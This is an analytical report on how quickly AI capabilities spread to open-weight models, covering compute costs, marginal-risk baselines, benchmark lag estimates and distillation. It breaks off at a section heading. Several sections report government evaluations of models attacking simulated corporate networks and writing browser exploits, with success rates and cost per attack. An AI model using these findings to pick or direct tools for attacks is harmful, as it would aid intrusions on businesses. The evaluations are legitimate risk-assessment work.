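*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) begins with the falling cost of training AI to a given level of performance. Training a program to classify images with 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The cost fell because chips delivered more computation per dollar and better algorithms needed less computation.

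This lets more people afford any given level of performance (the access effect) and gives everyone more performance for the same money (the performance effect). The biggest spenders therefore tend to discover new capabilities first, including dangerous ones, and smaller developers reproduce them later.

A follower's effective compute, meaning its computation adjusted for better algorithms, can grow quickly even as it falls further behind the leader's. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that the training compute needed for a given capability falls about sixfold a year. As an illustration rather than a forecast, suppose that the leader and follower each start with a budget of $100 million, and that the leader's triples every year while the follower's stays fixed. The leader's effective compute then grows 18-fold a year and the follower's grows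 sixfold.

| Years from start | Cost of the original $100 million capability | Leader's effective compute (start = 1) | Follower's effective compute (start = 1) | Follower's lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100 million | 1 | 1 | None |
| 1 | $16.7 million | 18 | 6 | 0.38 years |
| 2 | $2.8 million | 324 | 36 | 0.76 years |
| 3 | $0.46 million | 5,832 | 216 | 1.14 years |

The lag is the time since the leader had as much effective compute as the follower has now. If both start with the same amount, the follower's compute grows by a factor of 6^*t* in *t* years. The leader reached that level at time *s*, where 18^*s* = 6^*t*, so *s* = *t* × ln 6 / ln 18, or about 0.62*t*. The lag therefore grows by 1 − ln 6 / ln 18, or about 0.38 years, every year. A follower that starts out behind has a longer lag, but the lag grows at the same rate.

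The sixfold figure is very uncertain. Ho and colleagues put 179 models on a single capability scale, measured how capability rose with compute within three generations of Meta's Llama models, and used that relationship to estimate how much algorithms had improved. Their results ranged from no reduction to a 50-fold reduction each year in the compute needed for a given capability. At those rates, a capability that first cost $100 million would cost between $800 and $100 million three years later. Cheaper hardware, which the estimate excludes, would lower the price further.

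They also assume that efficiency improves equally for large and small training runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) gives reason to doubt this. An earlier study had estimated a 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023, but Gundlach and colleagues could account for less than a 100-fold gain at small scale. Most of the gains they could explain came from changes that help more as compute grows, especially the move to the transformer. They had to extrapolate from tiny test models, with at most 29 million weights. If they are right, a small developer gains less than sixfold.

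The example also assumes that the follower gets every improvement immediately, which secrecy prevents. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, analysed 809 models and found that methods shared across the field made training about 7.5 times more efficient between early 2023 and late 2024, or roughly threefold a year. If the follower gets only this shared improvement while the leader still gets a sixfold improvement each year, the original capability costs the follower $3.7 million after three years instead of $0.46 million, and the follower falls another 0.62 years behind each year.

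Distillation lets followers recover some of what developers keep secret, even from closed models. Publishing weights goes further by sparing followers the training cost altogether. Hardly any criminal or armed group will train a large model from scratch, so for these groups the example mostly shows how soon another organisation could afford to build the model and give it away.

A growing lag between the leaders and low-budget developers may not keep anyone safe. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025) argued in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* that low-budget models will eventually perform almost as well as the leaders', because each extra unit of compute improves performance less than the one before. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) showed in *Two AI Metrics Diverged* that this depends on how one measures performance. If the measure has a maximum, as a test score does, the follower's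 score eventually approaches the leader's. Without a maximum, the gap closes only when performance grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute, which itself grows extremely slowly.

Chess illustrates both cases. The best programs keep improving, but one running on a cheap smartphone can already beat the world champion. A stronger program is therefore useful for beating other programs but unnecessary for beating humans.

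The same distinction applies to misuse. Once a model can reliably guide a novice through a dangerous procedure, further improvement may add little to the harm, and falling costs will eventually bring that ability to many developers. But a better model remains an advantage when an attacker has to outpace an active defender. Pilz and colleagues suggest that leading developers could use their advantage for defence, such as by finding software flaws before weaker models do. They are less hopeful about biology, because even a better model may not find a cure for a disease that a weaker model helped create.

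### Marginal risk and its baseline

These arguments concern the spread of AI in general. A developer deciding whether to publish one model needs to know its marginal risk, the risk that this release would add. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) sets out six steps for assessing this:

1. Identify the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources.
2. Establish how much of that risk exists without open models.
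3. Establish what defences already exist.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk.
5. Consider how easily defenders could respond.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

The authors applied the steps to seven published analyses of misuse and found that most of them skipped at least one. In their own two worked cases, they knew of no evidence that malicious users had automated the search for software flaws with open models, but they found clear added harm from sexual images of real people made without consent, because open models let people without editing skills target a specific person. The finding on software flaws quickly became dated. Landolt and colleagues report that by 2026 a closed model had completed a simulated network intrusion from start to finish.

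The marginal risk of a new model depends on the baseline it is compared with. Suppose an attack succeeds 2% of the time when attackers have only search engines, 5% with existing models and 6% with a new one. The new model adds four percentage points compared with a world without AI, but only one compared with existing models. Five such releases in a row would raise the success rate from 5% to 10%, though each developer could truthfully say that its own model had added only one point.

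*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) calls this a "boiling frog" dynamic. Companies have an incentive to choose the more flattering baseline, and *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* found that they do not consistently specify which one they use. According to *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, some companies' policies let them weaken their safeguards if a rival has released a similarly capable model with weaker ones.

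The choice of baseline matters more for open weights. The baseline may fall when a company withdraws a closed model, but each open release raises it permanently because nobody can withdraw published weights. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) therefore calls it bad policy to judge an open release only against earlier ones.

It still makes sense to compare a new model with existing ones, because if an equally capable model is already free to download, withholding another prevents very little harm and gives up real benefits. That reasoning holds for one developer's decision at one point in time. Shevlane and Dafoe ask researchers to disregard the likelihood that someone else will publish anyway, and to choose the policy they would want the whole field to follow. Assessors can answer both questions by reporting risk relative to two baselines, one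 with existing models and one without language models. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) estimates the second baseline first, using historical cases and the known frequency of past events.

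## Benchmark measurements of how far open-weight models trail closed ones

The baseline for any release is what people can already download, so developers and regulators need to know how open-weight models compare with the best closed ones. Researchers express the difference in months, as the capability lag. Most estimates from 2026 fall between four and seven months. The lag is longer, perhaps eight to ten months, on tests whose questions developers cannot see in advance.

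### From test scores to months

A single test gives a poor estimate. Once the leading models get nearly everything right, their scores no longer show which is better, and few tests have been run on every model. Researchers therefore combine many tests into one score by estimating the difficulty of each task and the ability of each model, using the values that best fit all the results. This puts models evaluated on different tests on a common scale, as Ho and colleagues did when they estimated how quickly training costs fall. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that tests models, uses a similar scale. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), 400 extra points multiply a model's odds of solving a task by ten. If a model solves a task half the time, one scoring 400 points higher would solve it about 91% of the time.

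Researchers measure the lag by finding when a closed model first reached the open model's score. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, run by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6. It was released on 20 April 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5, from the previous August, scored 150.0 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro, from November, scored 153.5, so a closed model had passed K2.6's level at least five months earlier. But these scores are uncertain. K2.6's plausible range was 148 to 159, so it may have been as good as closed models newer than Gemini 3 Pro, or no better than much older ones.

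In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models had trailed closed ones by an average of three months, or 7 index points, since January 2023. The lag varied widely. DeepSeek-V2 took about 14 months to match GPT-4, while Meta's Llama 3.1 matched the best closed model until OpenAI released o1-mini in September 2024. For January to May 2026, Epoch AI found an average lag of four months, or 8 points, which is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The increase may be noise, since the earlier estimate had an uncertainty range of 1.1 to 5.3 months.

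Four months is also close to the shortest lag that the data allow. Epoch AI counts an open model as having caught up unless the closed one is better by more than chance could easily explain. When it required the open model to score higher, the lag rose to six months. Epoch AI finds that the best score on the index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that pace the leaders take about seven months to gain 8 points. Closed models therefore probably reached the same score six or seven months earlier.

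*How far behind are open models*, a May 2026 analysis, measures the lag separately on each of 17 benchmarks. It sets thresholds on each benchmark, usually every five percentage points, and counts the months between the first closed model and the first open model to cross each one. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview crossed several thresholds in September 2024, and DeepSeek's R1 crossed the same ones 4.3 months later. Across about 110 such cases, the recent lag was four to six months on benchmarks with public questions and eight to ten months on those with private questions. On both kinds of benchmark, the lag was smallest around R1's release in January 2025 and has grown since.

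Later evidence on general ability is limited. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of the group's findings, reports that open models trailed by about seven months on a September 2026 test of reasoning about photographs of IKEA furniture during assembly. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) reports that open models caught up much faster on an index that began only in October. Kimi K3.1 Pro reached the level of a US closed model in 93 days, and Amazon's Ergo matched Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in 177. The 93-day figure probably overstates K3.1 Pro's ability, since the model scored 46 or 47 on a separate index from the firm Artificial Analysis, 11 to 12 points behind the leaders.

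### Models that fit on a home computer

These estimates cover the best open-weight models of any size, and very few individuals could run the largest ones at home. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a single top-of-the-range gaming graphics card, costing under $2,500, matched the best models of 6 to 12 months earlier. LG's EXAONE 4.0, with 32 billion weights, scored 74% on a set of graduate-level science questions in July 2025. OpenAI's o1 had scored 75% in December 2024.

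Epoch warns that developers are more likely to tune small models to particular tests, so the practical lag may be somewhat longer. The finding is more than a year old and rests largely on question-and-answer tests and users' ratings, which are weak evidence of whether a small model can carry out a long task. At answering questions, though, models that run on a gaming computer seem to trail the frontier by months rather than years.

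### Government tests of hacking ability

Government testers have measured the lag most carefully for hacking. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tracked models' hacking skills since 2023 and published its first comparison of open and closed models in July 2026. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covers two open-weight models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro.

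The institute gave both models 70 narrow tasks, each of which tests a particular skill, such as finding software flaws or analysing a program without its source code. It graded the tasks by the experience a person would need:

- 18 for someone with a technical background but little knowledge of security
- 25 for an apprentice with one to three years in the field
- 19 for a practitioner with three to ten years
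- 8 for an expert with more than ten years

Each model had five attempts at each task and could use up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GLM-5.2 did about as well at all four levels of difficulty as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, both four months older. V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

AISI also tested the models on "The Last Ones", a simulated corporate network of about 20 machines, where a complete attack takes 32 sequential steps. The institute estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours. Each model made ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11, then stalled. It got as far as Opus 4.5, which was just under seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the best models at hacking even when it was new.

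From these results, AISI estimates that the lag is four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. The estimate applies only to the best open model at the time, since V4-Pro was more than seven months behind on the simulated network. The evidence for the shorter lag is stronger on the narrow tasks. AISI has only a few simulated networks, and a model that knows enough about hacking may still stall on one because it cannot carry out a long plan.

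Other groups' estimates are close to this. CAISI also found that GLM-5.2 was similar to Opus 4.6 in hacking ability, but its overall ability was closer to that of GPT-5.2, which was released six months before GLM-5.2. Lyptus Research used 291 tasks to estimate that open-weight models lag closed ones by 5.7 months, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

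### Kimi K3 and its successors

The British and American institutes tested Kimi K3 together and first published their results days before Moonshot released the weights. According to UK AISI / CAISI (2026), K3 reached step 17 of "The Last Ones" on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable US models. K3 completed the entire attack in one of its ten runs. Four closed models had already done so, the best of them in six or seven of ten runs.

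An attacker who fails can try again, so one success in ten matters more than the average result. If each run had an independent 10% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in ten runs would be about 65%. But ten runs are too few to establish the rate, which could plausibly be below 1% or above 40%. The network was also an easy target because it had no defenders or security software, K3 began with access to it, and its designers had deliberately left a route through. The evaluators concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended business networks on its own if someone directed it to and gave it initial access.

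K3 was further behind on ExploitBench, a public test from Carnegie Mellon University. The test uses 41 recent flaws in the software that runs web pages' code in Google's Chrome browser, and scores models by how much control of the target they can gain from each. *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that K3 scored 32.2%, while the leading US models averaged 76.2%. K3 never achieved the most severe result, the ability to run any code on the target, while the best US models achieved it on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting either the exploits or the network attack.

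In August, Z.ai published scores for its next model, GLM-5.3, that suggested almost no lag behind closed models. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, which tests whether models can find known flaws, and beat Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. On ExploitBench, it came third behind those two among the models Z.ai tested. But in October, Epoch AI combined several hacking tests and found that GLM-5.3 was the best open-weight model but six to seven months behind the closed frontier. Epoch's estimate is the better guide because a developer chooses which results to announce.

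The newest measurement, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), is from 8 December. It compares Moonshot's latest model, released in October and as open weights in November, to one that Anthropic released in June. The two models performed similarly on three new simulated networks with stronger security than "The Last Ones". On one of them, Kimi completed the attack in three of ten runs and Mythos 5 in two, according to Data Governance Signal's *UK AI Security Institute finds open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos*. That difference is too small, over so few runs, to show that either model is better. Kimi also succeeded once on a harder network, and neither model completed the hardest.

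This implies a lag of four to five months, and AISI judges that the gap has "broadly held" since July. Closed models had made some of their largest recorded jumps in hacking ability in spring 2026, and in July nobody knew whether open models would follow. K3.1 Pro is the first open-weight model to reach the level of Mythos 5.

### What an attempt costs

Open models are also cheaper to use. AISI calculated that, at the developers' advertised prices, a 100-million-token run on "The Last Ones" cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. But V4-Pro made less progress, so a fairer comparison uses only the narrow tasks that both models in a pair solved every time.

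| Model | Cost per task |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $15.17 |
| GLM-5.2 | $6.12 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | $12.50 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | $0.28 |

V4-Pro was about 45 times cheaper than Opus 4.5 on tasks that neither model ever failed. The institute ran the open models through other hosts, so its actual costs may have differed. People who run the weights themselves pay for hardware and electricity instead, and the hardware for a model this large costs far more than a few runs at these prices.

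*Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro cost about $42 per successful attack in the December tests. If that figure covers only the successful runs, and failed runs cost about as much, an attacker who succeeds three times in ten would spend around $140 per success.

Attacking real software costs more, but almost any criminal group could still afford it. In October 2026, Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3, a downloadable model half a year behind the frontier, could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working exploits before users had received the update. It did so for six releases at roughly $1,000 each. Landolt and colleagues had assumed in their model that attackers can learn from a defender's patch, as GLM-5.3 did here.

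### Why the estimates disagree

The estimates below cover different models, dates and skills, so they would differ somewhat even if every measurement were perfect.

| Source | Published | What it measured | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General ability | 3 |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General ability | 4 (6 by the stricter rule) |
| *How far behind are open models* | May 2026 | Public tests | 4–6 |
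| *How far behind are open models* | May 2026 | Private tests | 8–10 |
| Lyptus Research, in The Decoder | 2026 | Hacking tasks | 5.7 |
| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2, general ability | About 6 |
| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2, hacking | About 4 |
| AISI | July 2026 | Hacking | 4–7 |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Hacking | 6–7 |
| AISI | December 2026 | Simulated network attacks | 4–5 (from release dates) |

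**Tuning to benchmarks** makes the lag look shorter than it is. A developer can train a model on the questions in a public test, or on very similar ones, and raise its score without making it much better at anything else. The longer lag on private tests suggests that developers of open models do this more than developers of closed ones. Z.ai said that GLM-5.2 ranked between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in coding ability. But CAISI found GLM-5.2 significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench, a private test in which models rewrite a program in a different programming language.

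CAISI's scores, in per cent, also show that the choice of subject matters:

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (OTIS AIME) | 98.6 | 97.1 | 100.0 | 99.5 |
| Graduate science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
| Fixing reported software bugs (SWE-Bench Verified) | 75.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
| Rewriting programs (PortBench) | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
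| Developing exploits (ExploitBench) | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |

The mathematics and science questions are now too easy to separate these models, so including them makes open and closed models look more alike. Tuning to public tests cannot be the whole explanation, because ExploitBench is also public and the gap there is large. In late 2025, CAISI found a similar pattern in an earlier open model, Kimi K2 Thinking, which slightly outscored GPT-5 on one mathematics test but solved only 40% of the tasks in a hacking test, compared with 73.5% for GPT-5.

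In *Import AI 465*, Clark saw signs that Moonshot had tuned Kimi K3 to benchmarks in a way that somewhat weakened its wider ability. Clark co-founded Anthropic, which sells closed models and competes with Moonshot, but the results on private tests suggest the same thing.

Some private tests may instead overstate the lag. OpenAI had access to material from FrontierMath, a private mathematics benchmark, which may have raised closed models' scores. The true lag on unfamiliar problems could therefore be a little below eight to ten months. *How far behind are open models* nonetheless speculates that the lag on real work is longer still, because large closed developers have more business customers to learn from.

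**Unreleased closed models** also make the lag look too short. Developers sometimes finish a model months before they sell it, or never sell it, and Epoch AI can score only models with enough public results. But in October 2025, Epoch AI did not yet have enough results to score OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, which probably made open models look further behind than they were.

**Weak elicitation**, meaning that testers get less out of a model than a determined user would, mostly makes open models look worse. AISI made no special effort to get the best out of GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro and thinks it slightly underestimated them. When CAISI left out an instruction that Z.ai recommends for mathematics, GLM-5.2's scores fell by 5 to 10%. Outside hosts may also run faulty copies of open models, so CAISI ran the weights on its own servers and checked that it could reproduce some of Z.ai's results.

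CAISI tested the closed models with some of their safeguards switched off to measure their full capabilities. Ordinary customers get versions that block many hacking requests. The practical lag may therefore be shorter than the measured one for someone planning a crime, who may find an open model that does not refuse more useful than a stronger closed model.

**Token limits** lower all models' scores, because a model may run out of tokens before it finishes a task it could otherwise complete. In work reported by The Decoder, GPT-5.3-Codex could handle tasks that take a person 3.1 hours with two million tokens, and 10.5 hours with ten million. The effect on open models' lag is less clear. AISI's comparisons on narrow tasks came out the same when it raised the limit from 2.5 million tokens to 50 million. But testers usually give every model the same number of tokens, while an attacker has a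 fixed budget. The price of one run with Opus 4.5 buys about 70 runs with V4-Pro. The extra runs help a patient attacker if the cheaper model sometimes succeeds, but not if it stalls at the same step every time.

**The tests had no active defenders**, so every model looks more dangerous than it would be against a well-run company. "The Last Ones" imposed no penalty for setting off alarms. The networks in AISI's December tests had basic protections such as real-time antivirus software, and K3.1 Pro still got through two of them at least once. Nobody has measured how a human security team would change the lag. A team might lengthen the lag, because a weaker model that needs more attempts gives defenders more chances to notice.

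## Cost and computing records that show why few companies build frontier models

Only a handful of companies have built the closed models that open developers are trying to match, because the work around the final training run, especially experiments, costs the leading companies billions of dollars a year. The final run costs far less. Renting the chips for Kimi K2.5's run would cost roughly $13 million, which many companies could afford. No known criminal or terrorist group has billions of dollars to spend on developing a model, but these groups don't need that money if a company that has it publishes the result.

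### What a frontier developer pays for

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that AI chips equivalent to about 16 million Nvidia H100s were running worldwide at the end of 2025. By the same measure, OpenAI used about 1.7 million, Anthropic at least a million, and Elon Musk's xAI between 600,000 and 700,000. Google and Meta each owned more than OpenAI used, but they use many of their chips to select advertisements and videos or, in Google's case, to serve cloud customers. The five companies' frontier laboratories together probably used less than half of the world's supply, but few organisations can pay for a million chips at once.

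The chips also need electricity. OpenAI's data centres had a capacity of 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, up from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023. One gigawatt is about the output of a large nuclear reactor. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that a one-gigawatt data centre costs $38 billion to build and $0.9 billion a year to operate. Developers in China have much smaller sites. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimates that a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia has 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

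Technology companies pay for most of this construction and rent much of the capacity to AI developers. In April, Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) put the largest cloud companies' expected AI spending for 2026 at nearly $700 billion. Plans had grown by October, when Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026) put capital spending for the year at about $220 billion for Amazon, up to $205 billion for Alphabet, about $170 billion for Microsoft and up to $145 billion for Meta. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that Anthropic rents most of its chips and has signed contracts for about $800 billion worth.

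Epoch AI has broken down spending at Anthropic and two Chinese developers that publish weights, in millions of dollars:

| | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, January–September 2025 | Z.ai, January–June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing for research and training | 4,100 | 142 | 183 |
| Computing to serve users | 2,700 | 38 | 9 |
| Staff | 2,900 (with other costs) | 48 | 72 |
| Other | | 86 | 48 |
| Total spending | 9,700 | 314 | 312 |
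| Revenue | 4,500 | 53 | 27 |

The Anthropic column relies on press reports, so it is less certain than the other two, which come from the companies' share prospectuses. It is also out of date. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You) reports that the company spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* (Dina, 2026) puts that quarter's spending at 58% of revenue. Chinese developers have much less income to draw on. Epoch AI found that China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic together earn from AI.

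Skilled staff are expensive too, and the richest companies pay the most. Junior research scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around $350,000 a year, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026).

Data is harder to price because developers took much of it from the web for free but can face legal costs later. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over pirated books. The amount of data a model needs is also growing. Epoch AI found that recent open-weight models had trained on about 20 times more data per weight than a 2022 study recommended for the best performance from a fixed amount of computing. The extra training costs the developer more, but it lets a smaller model reach the same ability, which makes it cheaper for everyone else to run.

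Less than a third of Anthropic's $8.9 billion computing bill in the first half of 2026 went to serving users, according to Downing. A developer that publishes its model's weights can leave some of the work of serving users to other hosts, as Moonshot does.

### One training run and the whole programme

In January 2025 many news stories said that DeepSeek had built R1 for less than $6 million. The figure came from the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) and covered only the training of V3, the model that DeepSeek later turned into R1. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 Nvidia H800s, a version of the H100 made for the Chinese market. The training took 2.788 million chip-hours, which comes to $5.576 million at an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour.

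DeepSeek said its reported training cost for V3 left out earlier research and experiments. The figure also left out salaries, and DeepSeek had to buy its chips before it could train anything. SemiAnalysis estimated in early 2025 that the company had spent well over $500 million on hardware during its history. DeepSeek later reported that turning V3 into R1 cost another $294,000 in chip time.

Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated the share of developers' research computing spending that went into training released models. The share was 9.6% of about $5 billion for OpenAI in 2024, 22.6% of $141 million for MiniMax, and 12.3% of $216 million for Z.ai. The rest paid for small-scale trials, artificial training data, failed ideas and unreleased models. These shares are rough because Denain and Wu had to assume how efficiently each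 company used its chips and what it paid for them. Leaving out MiniMax's video models lowers its share to about 12%.

Nobody has published the same breakdown for DeepSeek. If V3's training took between 9.6% and 22.6% of the computing used to develop it, the total computing cost was between $25 million and $58 million, which still excludes staff.

The smaller figure still matters to a company that wants to copy V3, because DeepSeek published its method and a follower can skip many of the experiments that failed. Denain and Wu reasoned that companies behind the frontier should therefore put a larger share of their computing into final runs. MiniMax's figure fits that expectation but Z.ai's does not, and three companies are too few to settle the question. Both companies still used over three-quarters of their research computing for work other than final runs, which suggests that following costs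 much more than the $5.6 million figure implies.

### Better algorithms and the compute barrier

Denain and Wu calculate the cost of training compute by dividing the number of operations by the number a chip actually performs in an hour, then multiplying by the hourly rental price. An H100-class chip can perform at most 9.89 × 10^14 operations a second. If it achieves 25% of that and costs $2 an hour, then 10^24 operations cost about $2.2 million. The costs in this table use those assumptions. The compute estimates and index scores come from Epoch AI.

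| Model | Release | Weights | Training compute (operations) | Cost of final run | Capabilities index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Closed | 2.1 × 10^25 | $47 million | 126.0 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | Closed | 5.0 × 10^26 (speculative) | $1.1 billion | 147.4 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Closed | 6.6 × 10^25 (speculative) | $150 million | 150.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | August 2025 | Open | 4.9 × 10^24 | $11 million | 140.8 |
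| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | Open | 4.2 × 10^24 | $9 million | 146.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | Open | 5.8 × 10^24 | $13 million | 148.2 |

The costs could easily be off by a factor of two. The ranges that Denain and Wu consider plausible for ordinary training put Kimi K2.5 anywhere from $7 million to $33 million. Even so, Kimi K2.5 took much less compute than several models with similar or lower scores. GPT-5 took about 11 times as much compute as Kimi K2.5 and scored slightly higher, while xAI's Grok 4 took about 86 times as much and scored slightly lower. GPT-4, which led the field in 2023, took more than three times as much compute as Kimi K2.5 and scored 22 points lower.

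Some of this comes from open developers tuning their models to do well on tests, and some from distillation, in which case part of the compute behind Kimi K2.5's abilities was spent training the models it learned from. Much of it comes from better algorithms.

Anthropic provided stronger evidence for the role of algorithms on 4 December 2026. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), wrote that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had taken under 10^26 operations to train. Kaplan added that algorithmic progress had dominated recent growth in capabilities and that outsiders had usually overestimated the company's training compute. At the prices above, 10^26 operations cost about $225 million.

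The disclosure covers only "most" models, which could exclude the largest ones, Mythos and Fable, as Vladimir Nesov points out in a reply to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. The post itself notes that the figure includes the later stages of training, so Anthropic did not hide a large expense there. Not all developers have stopped scaling up. Our World in Data gives OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, the highest estimate of any model, about 9.4 × 10^26, or some 160 times Kimi K2.5's figure. Since Kaplan says that outsiders' estimates for Claude were too high, estimates for other closed models may be too high as well.

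The compute needed for a single training run no longer convincingly explains why so few companies build frontier models, because several governments and many large companies could find $225 million. A company's total supply of compute is a more plausible barrier. If about two-thirds of Anthropic's computing bill in the first half of 2026 went to research and training, that was roughly $6 billion, enough for some 26 runs of 10^26 operations. Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Researchers need it even to improve algorithms, because they find better ones by running experiments. *My picture of the present in AI* attributes perhaps 60 to 80% of AI progress to algorithms but lists compute for experiments among the things that algorithmic progress depends on.

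However, algorithms spread more easily than data centres, because a developer that learns of an improvement can use it on whatever chips it has. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS) predicted some years ago that rising costs might leave an oligopoly at the frontier while the cost of training a model of any given ability fell about 1,000-fold in five years. Both predictions look reasonable so far.

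Even the cheapest of these runs costs far more than nearly any violent group could afford. Aum Shinrikyo spent $69 million in today's money on its sarin programme, enough to pay for Kimi K2.5's final training run five times. But the sect would also have needed researchers who knew what to run, and a much bigger budget to cover their mistakes.

Kaplan's disclosure matters more to regulators, because several laws and proposals use training compute to determine which models they cover. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, argued that a threshold of 10^26 operations would miss some highly capable models, as IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports. Anthropic now recommends 10^25, which would cover more of its own models. By Epoch AI's estimates, none of the three open-weight models in the table would reach even the 10^25 threshold.

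### Distillation

Distillation requires far less data than initial training. Epoch AI estimates that distilling R1 takes around 4 billion tokens, while V3's initial training used 14.8 trillion. Anthropic has accused MiniMax of collecting over 13 million exchanges with Claude, which Epoch AI thinks could have yielded 100 billion tokens.

DeepSeek's own experiments show how much ability survives. It trained several of Alibaba's smaller Qwen models on R1's answers and tested them, with these results in per cent:

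| Model | Competition mathematics (AIME) | Graduate science questions (GPQA) |
|---|---|---|
| R1, the teacher | 79.8 | 71.5 |
| Qwen, 32 billion weights | 72.6 | 62.1 |
| Qwen, 14 billion | 69.7 | 59.1 |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 55.5 | 49.1 |
| Qwen, 1.5 billion | 28.9 | 33.8 |

The 32-billion-weight student model kept most of R1's performance on both tests and fits on a good gaming computer, while the smallest student lost more than half of that performance. Mathematics problems with checkable answers are an easy case for distillation, and Epoch AI found much smaller savings across many subjects. Olmo 3, an open model whose developers used distillation as one step among several, outperformed comparable models after training on a sixth as many tokens, which suggests several-fold savings at most.

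Many Chinese and open developers have about a tenth of the leaders' compute. Epoch AI's best guess is that distillation makes up for much of that gap but not all. A student model can't learn from models that developers keep internal, and reasoning skills seem to require large-scale trial and error by the student model itself. A follower also has to wait for its own training run to finish while the leader keeps advancing.

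The most prominent accusation came from Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, who said Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on the best outputs of Anthropic's Fable, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The Decoder sees some support for this in K3's test scores. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so a model distilled from Claude would learn general skills but little about hacking, and K3 was weaker at hacking. This weakness could have other causes, such as Moonshot putting less effort into hacking, and K3.1 Pro matched Mythos 5 in AISI's simulated attacks only months later. If The Decoder's explanation is right, a closed model's safeguards can limit what others learn from it as well as what its customers do with it.

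### Rented and smuggled chips

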